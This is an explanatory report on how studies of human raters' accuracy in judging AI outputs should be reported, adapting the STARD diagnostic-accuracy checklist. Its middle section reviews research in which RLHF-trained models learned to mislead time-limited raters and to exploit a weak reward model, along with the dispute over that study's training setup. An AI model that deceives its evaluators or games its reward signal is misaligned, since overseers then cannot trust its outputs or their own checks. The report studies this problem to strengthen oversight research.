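# Reporting Standards for Studies of How Accurately People Judge AI Outputs

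## What a study of rater accuracy measures

A study of rater accuracy tests how well people judge the output of AI systems. Researchers gather a sample of outputs, such as answers to questions, computer programs or the plans of an AI agent, and ask raters to decide whether each one is correct. Many papers call these raters annotators, labellers or evaluators. The researchers then compare the raters' judgments with more trusted results from a reference standard. This is the best procedure available for establishing correctness, such as running unit tests on a program or having experts judge the outputs without a time limit, but it can still give wrong results.

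In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, some with AI help, on 3,957 items that ranged from factual questions to unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, committees of three were right 62.5% of the time.

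These figures are not enough to conclude that people have become worse at judging AI. One figure describes individuals and the other a committee vote; with a majority vote, Jain and colleagues' raters reach 80.6%. The tasks also differ, and Shi and colleagues deliberately picked datasets on which both people and models make mistakes. To compare the two figures, readers need to know a good deal about how each team ran its study. A reporting checklist for such studies specifies which of those details papers should routinely state.

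### Why the verdicts matter

Developers use people's verdicts to train models. After initial training on large amounts of text, a language model tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. The main remedy, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranks an output, developers combine the rankings. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Some variants, such as Direct Preference Optimization, omit the reward model but still train on human preferences.

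Raters' mistakes can end up in the model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want, such as a working program, what raters approve when short of time, and the reward model's approximation of that approval. If raters usually miss an error, the reward model can learn to score it as a success.

Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer a rater prefers is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A study in which raters judge whether an answer is correct therefore measures a skill close to, but not quite the same as, the one they need to produce preference data for RLHF.

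It is also unclear how much human feedback goes into the newest models. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data as unknown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4 used standard chat-based RLHF data. Some model generations later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the jobs of its crowd workers.

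Human verdicts are also the standard for evaluating models. Wen and colleagues observe that developers keep using fallible ratings for this because they lack an alternative. When a language model does the grading, researchers usually check its grades against human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate a judge's error rates from responses that people have also graded, and it treats the human grades as correct.

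That assumption can matter a great deal. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an automated judge of task success passed 39.9% of the agent runs that people had failed, and failed only 1.8% of the runs that people had passed. These figures measure the judge's mistakes, and show it to be far too lenient, only to the extent that the people were right. On a separate question in the same study, whether the agent had complied with policy, the human annotators also struggled. Shi and colleagues write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", however many automated judges are used in between.

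### One hundred outputs

All the usual measures of rater accuracy come from a table with four counts. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are not. A rather lenient rater reads them all, approves 70 and rejects 30. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Output is incorrect | 16 | 24 | 40 |
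| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

This is the two-by-two table. The rows come from the reference standard and the columns from the rater.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | share of outputs that the rater judges correct | 70/100 = 70% |
| Base rate (c) | share of outputs that are in fact correct | 60/100 = 60% |
| Approval–correctness gap | approval rate minus base rate | +10 points |
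| Overall error rate | share of verdicts that are wrong | (16 + 6)/100 = 22% |
| False acceptance rate (FA) | share of incorrect outputs that the rater approves | 16/40 = 40% |
| False rejection rate (FR) | share of correct outputs that the rater rejects | 6/60 = 10% |

Accuracy, the figure that most often appears in the headline, is 100% minus the overall error rate, so 78% here. FA is a share of the 40 incorrect outputs, not of all 100 or of the 70 that the rater approved. Someone who has only the approved outputs would instead want to know that 16 of those 70, or 23%, are wrong.

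The approval–correctness gap is the number of wrong approvals minus the number of wrong rejections, here 16 minus 6. Because the two kinds of error can cancel, the gap does not show how often raters err. A rater who wrongly approved 11 of the same 100 answers and wrongly rejected 11 would approve 60 in total, which is the number of correct answers. The gap would be zero, but 22 verdicts would be wrong. A strict rater who wrongly approved 6 and wrongly rejected 16 would also make 22 errors, with a gap of −10 points.

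All three raters are 78% accurate, but their false acceptance rates are 40% for the lenient rater, 27.5% for the balanced one and 15% for the strict one. This difference should matter a great deal to a developer who is mainly worried about missed faults, and readers could not see it in a paper that reported only accuracy.

Something similar can happen with real raters. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of giving raters AI help. Across all items, committee accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. These overall figures don't show a larger shift in one of the datasets. Accuracy on its detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If each misjudged unsafe plan counts as an approval, FA on those plans rose from about 10% to about 19% and 15%. The comparison is observational,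 so the help may not have caused the shift.

Wen and colleagues report four of the six measures under different names. They call the base rate "correctness", the approval rate "human approval", and the overall error rate the "human evaluation error rate". Their name for FA, the "human false positive rate", is problematic.

### What counts as a positive

A false positive is a positive verdict that is wrong. Authors decide which verdict counts as positive, and they do not all choose the same one.

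*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines a medical test's sensitivity as the proportion of people with the target condition who test positive, and its specificity as the proportion of people without it who test negative. A false positive is a person without the condition who tests positive. When people judge AI outputs, the fault that the rater is looking for corresponds to the condition, and rejecting an output corresponds to a positive result. A false positive is therefore a correct output that the rater rejects.

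Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explicitly follow this convention in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their raters were five language models, not people, which audited recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error. Rejecting an error counted as a hit, and rejecting a correct recommendation counted as a false alarm. In the most affected model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how they had been checked. Builders of automated safeguards tend to use similar terms in the same way. Anthropic uses "false positives" to mean uses that a safety classifier wrongly blocks. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), who monitor AI tools for schoolteachers, use the term to mean mistaken flags on acceptable outputs.

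Wen and colleagues instead treat approval as the positive, so a false positive is a wrong output that the rater accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* likewise uses "correct" as the positive in defining a judge's sensitivity and specificity. This choice is natural for anyone who starts by asking whether an output is correct, and it reverses the medical convention. The lenient rater above has a false positive rate of 40% by Wen and colleagues' convention and 10% by Chen and colleagues'. The same rater has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% when "correct" is the positive, and these figures swap when the fault is the positive.

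The denominator can change too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers, defines the false-positive rate as the share of a system's flags that are clearly false. By that definition the lenient rater's rate would be 20%, because 6 of the 30 rejections are mistaken. Such a rate can rise while the number of mistakes falls. In the benchmark, a more structured prompt for machine-learning papers took GPT-5.5 from 12 false positives in 131 flags (9%) to 9 in 69 (13%).

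So the same verdicts from one rater give a "false positive rate" of 40%, 10% or 20%, depending on the definition. All three definitions are defensible, and any of them is harmless if the paper states it. The term causes problems when a reader compares papers, or when a checklist asks for "the false positive rate" without defining it. This report therefore uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" from here on, because those terms name the verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* similarly uses "false pass" and "false fail". The letter c also has more than one meaning. Chen and colleagues use it, as is usual in signal detection theory, for how readily a judge rejects, but here it always stands for the base rate.

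### Reporting guidelines and their neighbours

A reporting guideline is a list of facts that a paper must state. The EQUATOR Network, an initiative that promotes better reporting of health research, defines it in *What is a reporting guideline?* as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text for one type of research, developed by an explicit method. Expert groups write most guidelines by a formal consensus procedure. The network's *What are reporting guidelines?* states that they "do not dictate how research must be conducted".

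Reporting standards differ from design standards in requiring only that researchers disclose what they did. For example, Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. A reporting guideline would require them to state those limits, which they do, whereas a design standard might require them to allow more time. A tool for judging risk of bias is meant for readers and reviewers, who use it to decide whether the stated limit is likely to have distorted the result. Medical reviewers use one called QUADAS for studies of diagnostic tests.

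People confuse complete reporting with study quality. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, concedes that her own team had turned a checklist into a total score that weighted every item equally, although nobody had validated the checklist as a measurement tool. A paper can report every item on a checklist and still describe a poor study, but complete reporting gives readers the chance to notice that the study is poor.

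As of December 2026 there appears to be no agreed reporting guideline for studies of how accurately people judge AI outputs, though one still in preparation would be easy to miss. Several documents come close:

- *HEDS 3.0* (2024) is a datasheet for describing a single human evaluation experiment in language technology. It has questions on the systems, the sample of outputs, the evaluators, the quality criteria and ethics, and its makers intend it for human evaluations generally, not for accuracy studies in particular.
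- The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, consulted 531 stakeholders and a panel of 48 experts to agree on 12 items. In the studies that the list covers, the chatbot is under test and not the person who judges it.
- *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends what to report when a language model is the judge, including whether the authors have corrected the scores for the judge's errors. This is the advice of one paper and not the product of a consensus.

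There are at least three views of what a reporting checklist for rater accuracy should look like. One treats the rater as a medical test and adapts STARD, the 30-item checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies that Bossuyt and colleagues updated in 2015. Another starts with agreement, meaning how often raters give the same verdict, right or wrong, and builds on GRRAS, the medical guideline for studies of reliability and agreement. The third is more modest and asks only for a few design facts, such as the number of raters and the full text of their instructions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) includes both of these among the questions it uses to code how papers report human evaluation. Whichever form it takes, a checklist may not change reporting much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, papers on diagnostic accuracy reported an average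 of 1.4 more items than before.

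## A study of misled raters and the dispute over what its report left out

In 2024 Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a language model better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong. Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive. Wen and colleagues claimed to show that ordinary training can do the same by accident, and called this "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended. In 2025 the paper appeared at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A dispute later arose over what it had left out.

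The experiments used two older models with seven billion parameters each, one a version of Llama 2 and the other of DeepSeek Coder, so the results don't directly show how well people judge the output of current models. They are still useful for designing a checklist, because Wen and colleagues reported a great deal about their raters and readers still lacked some facts they needed.

### The experiment

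For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The correct answers come from three to five people who worked without a time limit. Each question has four possible answers, but the team kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every unit test for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

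The researchers first trained each model to imitate example answers and then applied RLHF. On QuALITY they did this twice, with different reward models. The "task-specific" reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers. The "general" one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

No large set of human verdicts existed for APPS, so the team used a simple rule in place of human verdicts. In a pilot study, their raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. During training, a program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule tracked the raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness.

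The team hired 45 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to judge the QuALITY answers. After a practice round, it kept 35 and dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. To judge programs, the team hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. It dropped people who cheated, for instance by submitting text that looked like a chatbot's, or who tested programs carelessly.

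Raters judged the outputs of the starting model and the RLHF-trained model on 250 questions per dataset. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which model had produced an output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as approval, so a rater who chose "not sure" counted as rejecting the output. A verdict on a QuALITY answer earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and an unsure one earned $2. Wen and colleagues designed this scheme to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against reading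 the confidence levels as true probabilities.

| Setup | Change in approval rate | Overall error rate, before and after RLHF | FA, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues' opening figure shows that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

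Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in errors. Raters did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes for both QuALITY models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people.

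The raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The starting model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence for wrong answers, and its arguments could begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and defended the same answer throughout. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was easier to recognize as faulty.

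Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a flawed reward, and had raters judge answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the models misled raters much less. The team concluded that the flaws in the reward had caused the problem and that their training code was sound.

### What a careful reader has to dig for

Wen and colleagues write in the abstract that FA increased "by 24.1%" on QuALITY. The increase was 24.1 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is a relative increase of 59%. This number is for the task-specific reward, but the paper's opening figure shows results for the general reward. Someone who read only the first page could easily think both came from the same experiment.

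Wen and colleagues calculated FA only on questions that both models got wrong. They had a good reason, because this compares the two models on the same questions. But it leaves out every wrong answer to a question that the other model got right, so FA is not the false acceptance rate over all incorrect outputs. The starting model's FA also depends on which model it is paired with. QuALITY had only one starting model, yet its FA is 41.0% in one row of the table above and 46.7% in another.

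The pairing can't fully explain the difference, because the starting model's overall error rate, which isn't restricted in this way, also differs between the two rows (42.9% and 40.8%). The questions, the verdicts or the weights must have differed too.

The weights correct for the way the team chose its questions. The main text describes a random sample of 250. In a footnote, Wen and colleagues add that they had concentrated on a different set of questions earlier in the study and later reweighted the results. According to an appendix, they drew 200 questions from those that both models got right or both got wrong, keeping a balance between the two groups, and 50 from those that only one model got right. The appendix does not list the weights applied to the verdicts. If "balance" means equal numbers, each FA figure is based on about 100 questions.

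Wen and colleagues' formula for the human error rate also doesn't match their definition in words. They define the rate as how often the human evaluation is incorrect, but the formula compares true correctness with the training reward instead of the human verdict. The formula for FA has the same problem. Applied literally to APPS, it would give the share of wrong programs that pass the two simplest tests, without using any rater's verdict. This is almost certainly a mistake in notation, since the team states that its main results use only real people, but anyone who recalculated the results from the formulas would get different numbers.

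### Rebuilding the two-by-two table

Readers can fill in the whole two-by-two table if they know the approval rate, the base rate and the overall error rate. The error rate is the sum of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and the approval–correctness gap is their difference, so as shares of all outputs,

- wrong approvals = (overall error rate + gap) / 2
- wrong rejections = (overall error rate − gap) / 2

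In the invented example of 100 outputs, the lenient rater has an error rate of 22% and a gap of 10 points, so the calculation correctly gives 16 wrong approvals and 6 wrong rejections.

*Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, gives the error rates in its text but shows the levels of approval and correctness only in a bar chart. Readers who estimated those levels from the bars could reconstruct the table as weighted percentages, but not as counts. Released data would supply the counts. The paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, links to the trained programming model but no dataset, so the raters' verdicts, if they are public, are somewhere else.

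For the general reward, the published changes give a partial answer. Approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap between them grew by 11.2 points. The error rate rose by 7.4 points. By the formulas above, wrong approvals rose by 9.3 points as a share of all outputs, and wrong rejections fell by 1.9. This supports the main finding that the extra errors were wrong approvals.

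The published 23.5-point rise in FA covers only questions that both models got wrong. A later re-analysis gives a rough idea of how much this restriction matters. In it, Chandna and colleagues put the model's correctness in this setup at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. If these figures are about right, FA over all incorrect answers rose by somewhere between 16 and 19 points. That is still a large effect, but applying the published figure to all wrong answers would overstate it.

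### The re-analysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025, also presented at ICLR in 2026) that much of the effect may come from faults in the training setup. They had planned to build on the original study, but when they ran its code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer to nearly every question, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B in 88.5% of cases.

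The likely reason was in the code. During training, it cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86–88% of examples it did not. (This is itself an AI judge's verdict. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, which shows that it could do the reading but not that it could tell reliably when information was missing.)

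The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check an argument against the text and could reward only what sounded right. The model in training usually could not work out the answer, and the reward model could not penalise it for guessing. Chandna and colleagues argue that this left the model in training little to learn except how to sound convincing.

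They then tried to repair the setup that used QuALITY and the general reward, the only one they re-ran. With roughly the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose and correctness slipped. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. After these changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

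Chandna and colleagues conclude in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward model exploitation they had reproduced, but their own results do not quite support this. In a further run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the story text again. Correctness stayed close to chance, so the text clearly mattered a great deal for learning to answer. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so the change of model or prompts must have played some part. They acknowledge that they did not separate those two changes, and take the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile.

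They also did not repeat the human study. They assume that a model generally has to learn to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. This is reasonable, and Wen and colleagues explain the effect the same way. But a model whose correctness stays near chance could still become more persuasive, and only testing it on human raters would show whether it had.

The re-analysis casts less doubt on the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read. In the version of their post on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on APPS, but they did not run a corrected version of the experiment.

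### The authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues' post includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They describe their study as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case in which researchers can examine a failure. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to imitate supervisors who cannot check everything, just as people with limited time cannot check every claim a model makes against a long article. They add that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it, even if the leading laboratories have enough.

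They also reject the suggestion that they had in effect trained the model to deceive. They never instructed it to mislead people or rewarded it for doing so. The reward model was easy to fool, but they consider fooling a reward model quite different from fooling a person.

The study's design gives this last point some support. The trained model's arguments persuaded human raters even though they, unlike the reward model, could consult the story. The raters had only three minutes, however. A developer who trains a model with a weak automatic judge and relies on brief human checks to catch misleading arguments could have the same problem.

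The reply is a much weaker defence of how the team described its work. In the paper, Wen and colleagues contrast their study with earlier ones that used unusual methods, and say the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Readers accepted this description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, cites the gain of 9.4 points in approval and the loss of 1.8 in correctness as evidence of an illusion "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines". One commenter on the re-analysis objected that they had not understood the study as a model organism, and neither had the authors who cited it.

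Chandna and colleagues state that the paper never mentions the shortened stories or the missing passage. This is nearly right, though an appendix table does leave the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs. The table also leaves it out of the inputs for the model being trained, even though that model received part of it. A reader who noticed the omission would therefore probably have taken it for shorthand.

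### Do training details belong on the list?

Even if Chandna and colleagues are right about everything, missing text in the training data does not change the raters' verdicts. On questions that both models got wrong, 35 screened freelancers with three minutes and the passage approved 41.0% of the starting model's answers and 65.1% of those from the model trained with the task-specific reward. They did not know which model was which. Anyone who wants to know how well such people judge such outputs can still use these figures.

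The dispute leaves Wen and colleagues' explanation weak for QuALITY. They attribute the rise in FA to RLHF as developers ordinarily practise it, but the model in this experiment was trained with too little information and a reward model that could not check its answers. People found the model more convincing after this training, but the experiment does not measure how much of that effect would occur without those faults.

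Training details may also matter for the measurement, because training influences the kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that has learned to argue without the relevant text may invent evidence, while a model that has read the text may misinterpret it, and raters may be better at catching one kind of mistake than the other. This is a good reason to describe the mistakes and state what information the model had when it wrote the outputs. With those details reported, a full training history seems to add little for a reader who only wants to know how accurate the raters were.

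A universal requirement would also be impractical, because researchers who study a commercial model usually cannot find out how its developer trained it. Their results may still be good without that information. Existing forms for human evaluation do not seem to cover model training. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reproduces 20 questions from a datasheet by Shimorina and Belz, on topics such as the system's inputs and outputs, how researchers selected the outputs, and who judged them. The only question about training is about the evaluators' training.

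The requirement should therefore depend on what a paper claims. Any report on rater accuracy should identify the system that produced the outputs and say what information that system had. If the report also claims that a training method made raters more or less accurate, it should describe the training.

If that item said only "describe how the model was trained", it would not have caught this problem. Wen and colleagues could have ticked it honestly, because they named the starting models, the training algorithm, the software library and the sources of the rewards, and gave the number of training examples. The item would have to require authors to state what text the model and the reward model received during training, and whether anything had been cut. It should also require the code. A few lines of settings shortened the stories, and most authors would not think to mention such settings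 in a paper. Chandna and colleagues could find them only because the original team had published its code.

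## The case for reporting raters as a diagnostic test

The simplest argument for building on STARD is that studies of raters leave readers asking much the same things as studies of medical tests. Readers of Wen and colleagues' study struggled to find how the questions were chosen and what counts lay behind the percentages, and STARD covers both.

STARD defines a medical test broadly, as any method of gathering more information about a patient's health. In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) give an example in which the test is whether riding over speed bumps hurts. Of 34 people with appendicitis, 33 felt pain, but so did 21 of 30 people without it. The test's sensitivity is therefore 97% and its specificity 30%. A rater's verdicts on AI outputs can be tabulated against the correct answers in the same way.

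Raters can be reported as a diagnostic test even though they are people. A radiologist also has to decide whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and radiologists disagree. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise authors to describe the number, training and expertise of the people who read a test, so that others can judge whether they would get similar results with their own staff.

At least one study has already reported a judge of AI outputs in this way, although the judge was a language model. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether a prompt stops medical chatbots from giving confident answers when important information is missing. The automated judge was the index test, and three physicians supplied the reference standard. In a sample of 66 answers, the judge flagged all 6 that most of the physicians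 considered unsafe. Its specificity was only 55%, so it also flagged about 27 of the other 60. In this report's terms, FA was 0% and FR was about 45%.

### Why accuracy depends on the setting

Bossuyt and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity are "not fixed test properties". A test detects some cases more easily than others, so its measured accuracy depends on which cases are in the study. For example, Cohen and colleagues report that exercise tests for coronary artery disease detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three.

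The same should hold for raters. Suppose a rater catches 90% of glaring errors and 40% of subtle ones. If four in five errors in a sample are glaring, the rater will miss 20% of all errors. If four in five are subtle, the same rater will miss 50%, so FA more than doubles even though the rater and the number of errors are unchanged.

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses a simple model to show how large it can be. In the model, everyone whose measurement exceeds a fixed threshold tests positive. When the whole population shifts towards lower values and the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each varying by about 30%. If AI errors behave similarly, raters will miss a larger share of them as models improve, because more of the remaining errors will be close to right. This is a guess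 about raters, since the model describes medical measurements.

Researchers can also make a test look better by sampling clear cases and clear non-cases separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs inflated an odds ratio measuring test performance about threefold, though sensitivity itself did not triple. A rater study that mixes flawless answers with answers containing planted errors has a similar design. Whether this makes raters look better or worse depends on how obvious the errors are, which readers can't judge unless the paper describes them.

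Afrasyab's study shows how much a judge's apparent accuracy can depend on which model wrote the outputs. Afrasyab had a second automated judge, from another company, label the same answers. The first judge called more answers unsafe than the second did, by 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 for Grok 4.3. The physicians agreed with the second judge on every disputed answer they could assess. The gap was smaller for Grok partly because the first judge flagged few of its answers. Still, anyone who had tested the first judge only on Grok's answers could easily have missed how often it wrongly called answers unsafe.

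### How STARD and STARD-AI came about

STARD's items reflect more than one team's preferences. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2003), in *Towards complete and accurate reporting of studies of diagnostic accuracy*, trace the list to a 1999 meeting in Rome of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The team found 33 earlier checklists and drew up 75 possible items. At a two-day meeting in September 2000, researchers, editors and other experts cut these to 25. Where they could, they kept items that evidence linked to biased or variable results, though they concede that the evidence for several items was rather limited. They wrote one list for all kinds of tests because they expected authors and journals to accept it more readily than separate lists for each field.

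Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, describe how the 2015 version of STARD was developed. After reviewing 113 articles and reports, they put 33 existing and possible items to a group of 85 people in a two-round survey. The response rate was 86% in the first round and 93% in the second. A smaller committee then drafted the new list at a two-day meeting in Amsterdam, and 32 people, including junior radiologists and journal reviewers, tried it out. The final list has 30 items. New items include the planned sample size, the study protocol and the sources of funding. According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, more than 300 journals now endorse STARD, although endorsement has improved papers only modestly.

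Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* that STARD 2015 did not deal with matters that arise in medical AI, such as how developers prepare data and build a model. To fill this gap, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* in Nature Medicine. They consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items.

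*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Authors must now report who labelled the data and how experienced they were, which software version they used, and how developers built and trained the test. They must also state what expertise its users need, whether the dataset has the mix of cases expected in practice, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

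STARD-AI does not fit rater studies as it stands, because it is designed for studies in which the AI system is the test. In a rater study, people are the test and the AI outputs take the place of the patients. Some of the new items become useful if the raters are treated as the test. For instance, the item on how developers trained the AI would instead cover how researchers recruited, trained and screened the raters.

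### Translating the items

The numbers below are those of STARD 2015.

| STARD items | In a medical study, authors report | In a rater study, authors would report |
|---|---|---|
| 6–9: eligibility and sampling | Which patients could take part; how, where and when the team found them; whether it took them consecutively, at random or by convenience | Which system and prompts the outputs came from, and when; how the team chose them from the sampling frame; the same details for raters |
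| 10–11: index test and reference standard | How to repeat each, and why the team chose this reference standard | Raters' number, training, instructions, time limit and tools; how the team established correctness, and why in that way |
| 12: cut-offs | Which results count as positive, and whether the team decided this in advance | Which answers count as approval; how the team combined several verdicts; what makes an output "correct" |
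| 13: blinding | What the people reading each test knew about the patient and the other result | Whether raters knew the model or the reference answer; whether the people establishing correctness saw the raters' verdicts |
| 15–16: undecided and missing results | How the analysis handled them | The same, for "not sure" answers, skipped questions, expired time limits, broken outputs and outputs whose correctness nobody could settle |
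| 18: sample size | The intended number of patients, and the reason for it | The intended numbers of raters, outputs and incorrect outputs, and the reasons |
| 19: flow diagram | How many patients remained at each stage, and why others dropped out | One diagram for outputs and one for raters |
| 21: severity | How advanced the disease was, and what other conditions the remaining patients had | How serious the errors were and how hard to spot; which correct outputs might look wrong |
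| 23–24: results and precision | The two-by-two table, and estimates with confidence intervals | The same, with counts as well as percentages |
| 28–29: registration and protocol | The registration number, and where to find the full plan | Where to find a dated plan, including the rules for excluding raters |

The biggest change is to the meaning of "participants". In STARD, the participants are the patients, and the people who read the test appear only in the description of the index test. A rater study samples both outputs and people, and both samples affect how far its results generalize. If a team recruits 45 raters and keeps the 35 who did well in a practice round, the results describe people who passed that screening. The paper should therefore say how the team found and selected both the raters and the outputs.

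Both the raters' judgments and the reference standard can need a cut-off. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, and a different rule could have changed their error rates. When Afrasyab's reference standard counted an answer as unsafe if any physician, rather than a majority, thought so, the number of unsafe answers rose from 6 to 8, and the judge's sensitivity fell from 100% to 88%. Cohen and colleagues warn that researchers who choose a cut-off after seeing the results may pick the one that makes the test look best.

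Blinding does not require that raters know as little as possible, though it is often misunderstood that way. Cohen and colleagues say that the item does not recommend for or against giving raters extra information, because such information may reflect how people use the test in practice. A rater who normally sees an AI system's comments on an output should perhaps see them in the study too. Letting experts see the raters' verdicts before deciding what is correct is harder to defend, because the experts may follow those verdicts and make the raters appear more accurate than they are.

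Missing answers matter because they are often not missing at random. Afrasyab dropped 21 of one set of 90 answers because physicians had marked them impossible to judge or the text was cut off. These came disproportionately from answers that both automated judges had called unsafe. Cohen and colleagues describe several ways to handle such results. Authors can leave them out, treat them as a separate category, or calculate accuracy twice, counting them all first as errors and then as correct. Authors need to report which method they used and how many results it affected.

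The flow diagram shows whether every output went through both the raters and the reference standard. In the earlier invented example, a lenient rater approved 70 of 100 outputs, 16 of them wrongly, and rejected 30, of which 24 were faulty. Suppose experts are expensive, so the team has them check all 70 approved outputs but only 10 of the rejected ones. If those 10 are typical, 8 are faulty. The team then knows of 24 faulty outputs, 16 of which the rater approved, and calculates an FA of 67% when the true figure is 40%. The team could easily correct this if it reported the numbers at each stage. According to Cohen and colleagues, up to 26% of diagnostic studies have incomplete verification.

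The total number of outputs can be a misleading sample size, because FA depends only on the incorrect ones. Afrasyab enriched the sample with answers likely to be unsafe and still ended up with only 6 unsafe ones. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 61% to 100%, so the judge's FA could have been anywhere from 0% to 39%.

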